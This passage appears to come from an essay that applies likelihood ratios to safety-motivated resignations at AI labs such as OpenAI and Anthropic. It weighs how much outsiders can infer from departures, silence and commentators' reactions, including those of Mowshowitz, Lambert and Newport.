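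Sharma was well placed too. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that at Anthropic he had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An accusation from him that Anthropic had neglected those defences would have been strong evidence. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving, so his position gives an outsider little extra reason to believe that accusation.

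The row in which 0.5% of other insiders resign shows what happens when an outsider ignores the content of a complaint. Suppose 5% of a lab's staff think nobody should build superintelligence, and a tenth of them eventually quit over it at great personal cost. Those who quit make up 0.5% of the staff, ten times the original assumption, and none of them need believe that the lab has broken a promise. An outsider who learns only that somebody "quit over safety" should then raise their credence only to 32%, slightly below the figure for free criticism.

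Even 5% may be too low. Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that a substantial group of employees at the leading labs, though perhaps not a majority, hold views like Coxon's.

Once someone who resigned explains, as Coxon did, that their complaint is about AI in general, the outsider's credence in a problem inside the lab should go back to roughly 20%, however much that person gave up by leaving.

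### One resignation from a large staff

The ratio of 3.0 for a costly resignation applies to one insider whom the outsider was watching before that insider resigned. Newspaper readers are in a different position because they hear about whoever quits.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 insiders who behave as assumed. If the lab has no internal problem, about 0.35% of them, or three to four people, will resign at great cost, and the chance of at least one such resignation is about 97%. If the lab does have a problem, about ten people will resign at great cost, and at least one such resignation is practically certain. News of one therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03, and should raise the outsider's credence from 20% to less than 21%.

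The number of resignations is much more informative than the fact that there was one. Three would lower the credence to less than 1%, because even a lab without a problem would normally have that many. Seven would raise it to about 34%, and ten to about 93%.

Figures that precise are unreliable because they assume that employees decide independently and that the outsider knows how many resignations are normal. In practice, colleagues read the same messages, argue with each other and leave after the same disputes, so ten resignations may provide little more information than two or three.

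The assumed number of resignations is also probably too high. In September 2026 Lichtenberg counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from the leading labs since 2023, starting with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. Some costly resignations never make the news, but a rate of three or four per 1,000 insiders at a well-run lab would have produced many more than five.

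Suppose that believers and other insiders both resign at a tenth of the assumed rates. A costly resignation by one particular insider still has a ratio of 3.0, but the news that somebody has quit becomes more informative. At a lab with 1,000 insiders, the chance of at least one costly resignation is 29% without a problem and 65% with one, so the news would raise the credence to about 36%. At a lab with 5,300, the size of Anthropic's staff at its listing, the chances are 84% and nearly 100%, so the credence rises only to 23%. As labs grow, a single departure becomes weaker evidence, and an outsider who reacts to each one as strongly as in 2024 will overreact.

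Several departures close together do not always form a pattern. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four top figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI "loud quitting" within about a week in February 2026, but the three companies had thousands of employees between them. Four people leaving one team over the same broken promise would be far stronger evidence of a pattern.

An outsider who wants to use a rate should therefore choose a group in advance, count everyone who left it, and compare the result with turnover elsewhere in the company. According to Fortune, Kokotajlo has said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. That is a large share, and these people's work would have let them see neglect. But Kokotajlo is a critic of the company. An outsider would also need to know how many left for other reasons and what share of OpenAI's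 other researchers left over the same period.

### How a high price weakens silence

The more insiders must give up to resign, the more strongly each resignation suggests that they have serious concerns, and the less a lack of resignations suggests that they have none. This applies, for example, to a team of 20 insiders in which, as far as the outsider can tell, nobody has complained.

| What the outsider observes | Probability if there is a problem | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Credence falls from 20% to |
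|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody criticises the lab, when criticism is free | 24% | 50% | 0.49 | 11% |
| Nobody resigns, when resigning is costly | 81% | 93% | 0.87 | 18% |

When employees lose nothing by criticizing their lab, a team of 20 will probably include someone who speaks up if there is a problem, so silence from the whole team is reassuring. But if they can object only by resigning and giving up a fortune, most teams will lose nobody, whether or not there is a problem. If leaving would have cost staff millions, the fact that they stayed is therefore weak evidence of the lab's good conduct.

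The absence of resignations is more reassuring in larger groups. With 1,000 insiders and the lower resignation rates, the ratio for nobody leaving is about 0.5, close to that for a team of 20 who could have criticised freely but didn't. But somebody has usually left a group that size, so an outsider rarely sees this.

People inside labs could therefore help outsiders more by making it easier for others to criticize than by sacrificing more themselves. Forlini wanted more detail from Coxon, but suggested that Coxon's vagueness might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove everything. Each vague statement would be weaker evidence than a costly resignation. But if speaking became normal, outsiders could also learn something from a researcher's choice to stay silent.

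### How commentators have weighed the departures

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, gave the OpenAI departures of 2024 far more weight than one resignation would deserve, because so many people had left. He listed seven safety researchers who had gone within six months, compared with a Superalignment team of about 20. He thought people were reacting mostly to "the costly signal of leaving OpenAI", and less to the leavers' cryptic messages or silence.

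Mowshowitz was right to look at the rate of departures, but his comparison overstates it. OpenAI had fired two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, so at most five chose to leave. Kokotajlo worked on governance, so the seven did not all come from that team, and the group they left had more than 20 people.

Even if all five had belonged to a team of 20, the result would depend heavily on how an outsider classified their departures. If each was a costly resignation and the five decided independently, the earlier assumptions give a likelihood ratio of more than 200 and a credence of 98%. If all five were well-paid lateral moves, the credence is 22%. The actual departures were a mixture, since Leike went to a rival and Sutskever had a new project, but Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk.

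The decisions were also not independent. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for Leike, and he concedes that those two exits on their own might have been personal fallout from the board's attempt to fire Altman. If all five people had been reacting to that dispute, their departures would be only slightly stronger evidence than a single resignation, and the credence would be closer to 43% than to 98%.

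Mowshowitz partly avoided the mistake of reacting to whoever happened to quit. He wrote that if someone had asked him a week earlier whose departure would worry him most, leaving aside Altman and the board, he would have named Sutskever and Leike. He wrote this only after they had left, but it is believable because they ran the team responsible for controlling future systems. An outsider who really has picked out two people beforehand can use the higher ratio for particular insiders.

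Another of his arguments is weaker. He asked three AI models to rank the ten people who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on AGI safety, and over 70% of those they named had left. He called that "enemy action". But if 15% of a group leaves each year, about two-thirds of its original members are gone after seven years, and OpenAI was more than eight years old. Some people on the lists, such as Dario Amodei, had also become better known by leaving to found a rival, which made the models more likely to name them.

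Mowshowitz's view of silence agrees with the calculation. After he learned about OpenAI's secret exit agreements, he no longer thought the lack of accusations from former employees was strong evidence that all was well. He based his conclusion that the situation was "quite bad" partly on those agreements and on reports that the company had not honoured its pledge of compute to the Superalignment team. This evidence doesn't depend on what anyone gave up by leaving.

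Some of the people Mowshowitz quoted were unimpressed. One of them, Mason, thought the departures were probably a "nothingburger", because anyone who believed their company was about to destroy humanity would do more than resign and post cryptic messages. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He thought that if the leavers had known of a specific development that was about to cause a catastrophe, they would presumably have broken their agreements, unless they saw no use in it. But he was worried about something less dramatic, that OpenAI would not handle AGI responsibly when the time came. Someone can think that fairly likely and still keep their agreement to avoid being sued.

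Mowshowitz also complained that such sceptics leave a worried person no way to be convincing. They think anyone who doesn't ruin their life over the danger can't really be worried, and anyone who does must be a fool. In the calculation, the sceptic assigns a ratio of about 1 to every possible act. That is reasonable for someone who thinks insiders are no more likely to believe in a problem when it exists than when it doesn't, but the sceptic has to argue for it.

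Others gave the departures little weight because they had already made up their minds. Thane Ruthenis, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thought OpenAI's alignment researchers had been powerless before they left, so their leaving did not make disaster more likely in the obvious way. Someone with a credence of 90% in an internal problem would rise only to 96% after a costly resignation with a likelihood ratio of 3.0.

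The reactions to Coxon in 2026 focused more on the difference between sincerity and accuracy. Forlini and Lambert both accepted that Coxon meant what he said, but Forlini still wanted proof, and Lambert thought the chance of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing. After Robinson's essay appeared, 爱范儿 wrote that it would rather see real evidence that AI must slow down than one worried farewell letter after another.

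Lambert was sceptical of the forecast but still criticised the labs. He concluded from OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach that the leading labs were not watching their models closely enough. In some cases, OpenAI did not learn of the hacks for weeks. He could judge this from the lab's behaviour, without relying on anyone's resignation.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also wrote that he was more shocked by the responses of current employees, who had given up nothing, than by Coxon's claims, since former lab employees had made similar ones before. Evan Hubinger, then head of alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

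Newport doesn't believe the current kind of AI agent can become superintelligent, so he gave Hubinger's forecast no more credit than Coxon's. But Hubinger was in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic had a plan, and he had no obvious reason to understate his own team's progress. His admission is much better evidence on that point than Coxon's forfeited shares, even though he kept his job when he made it.
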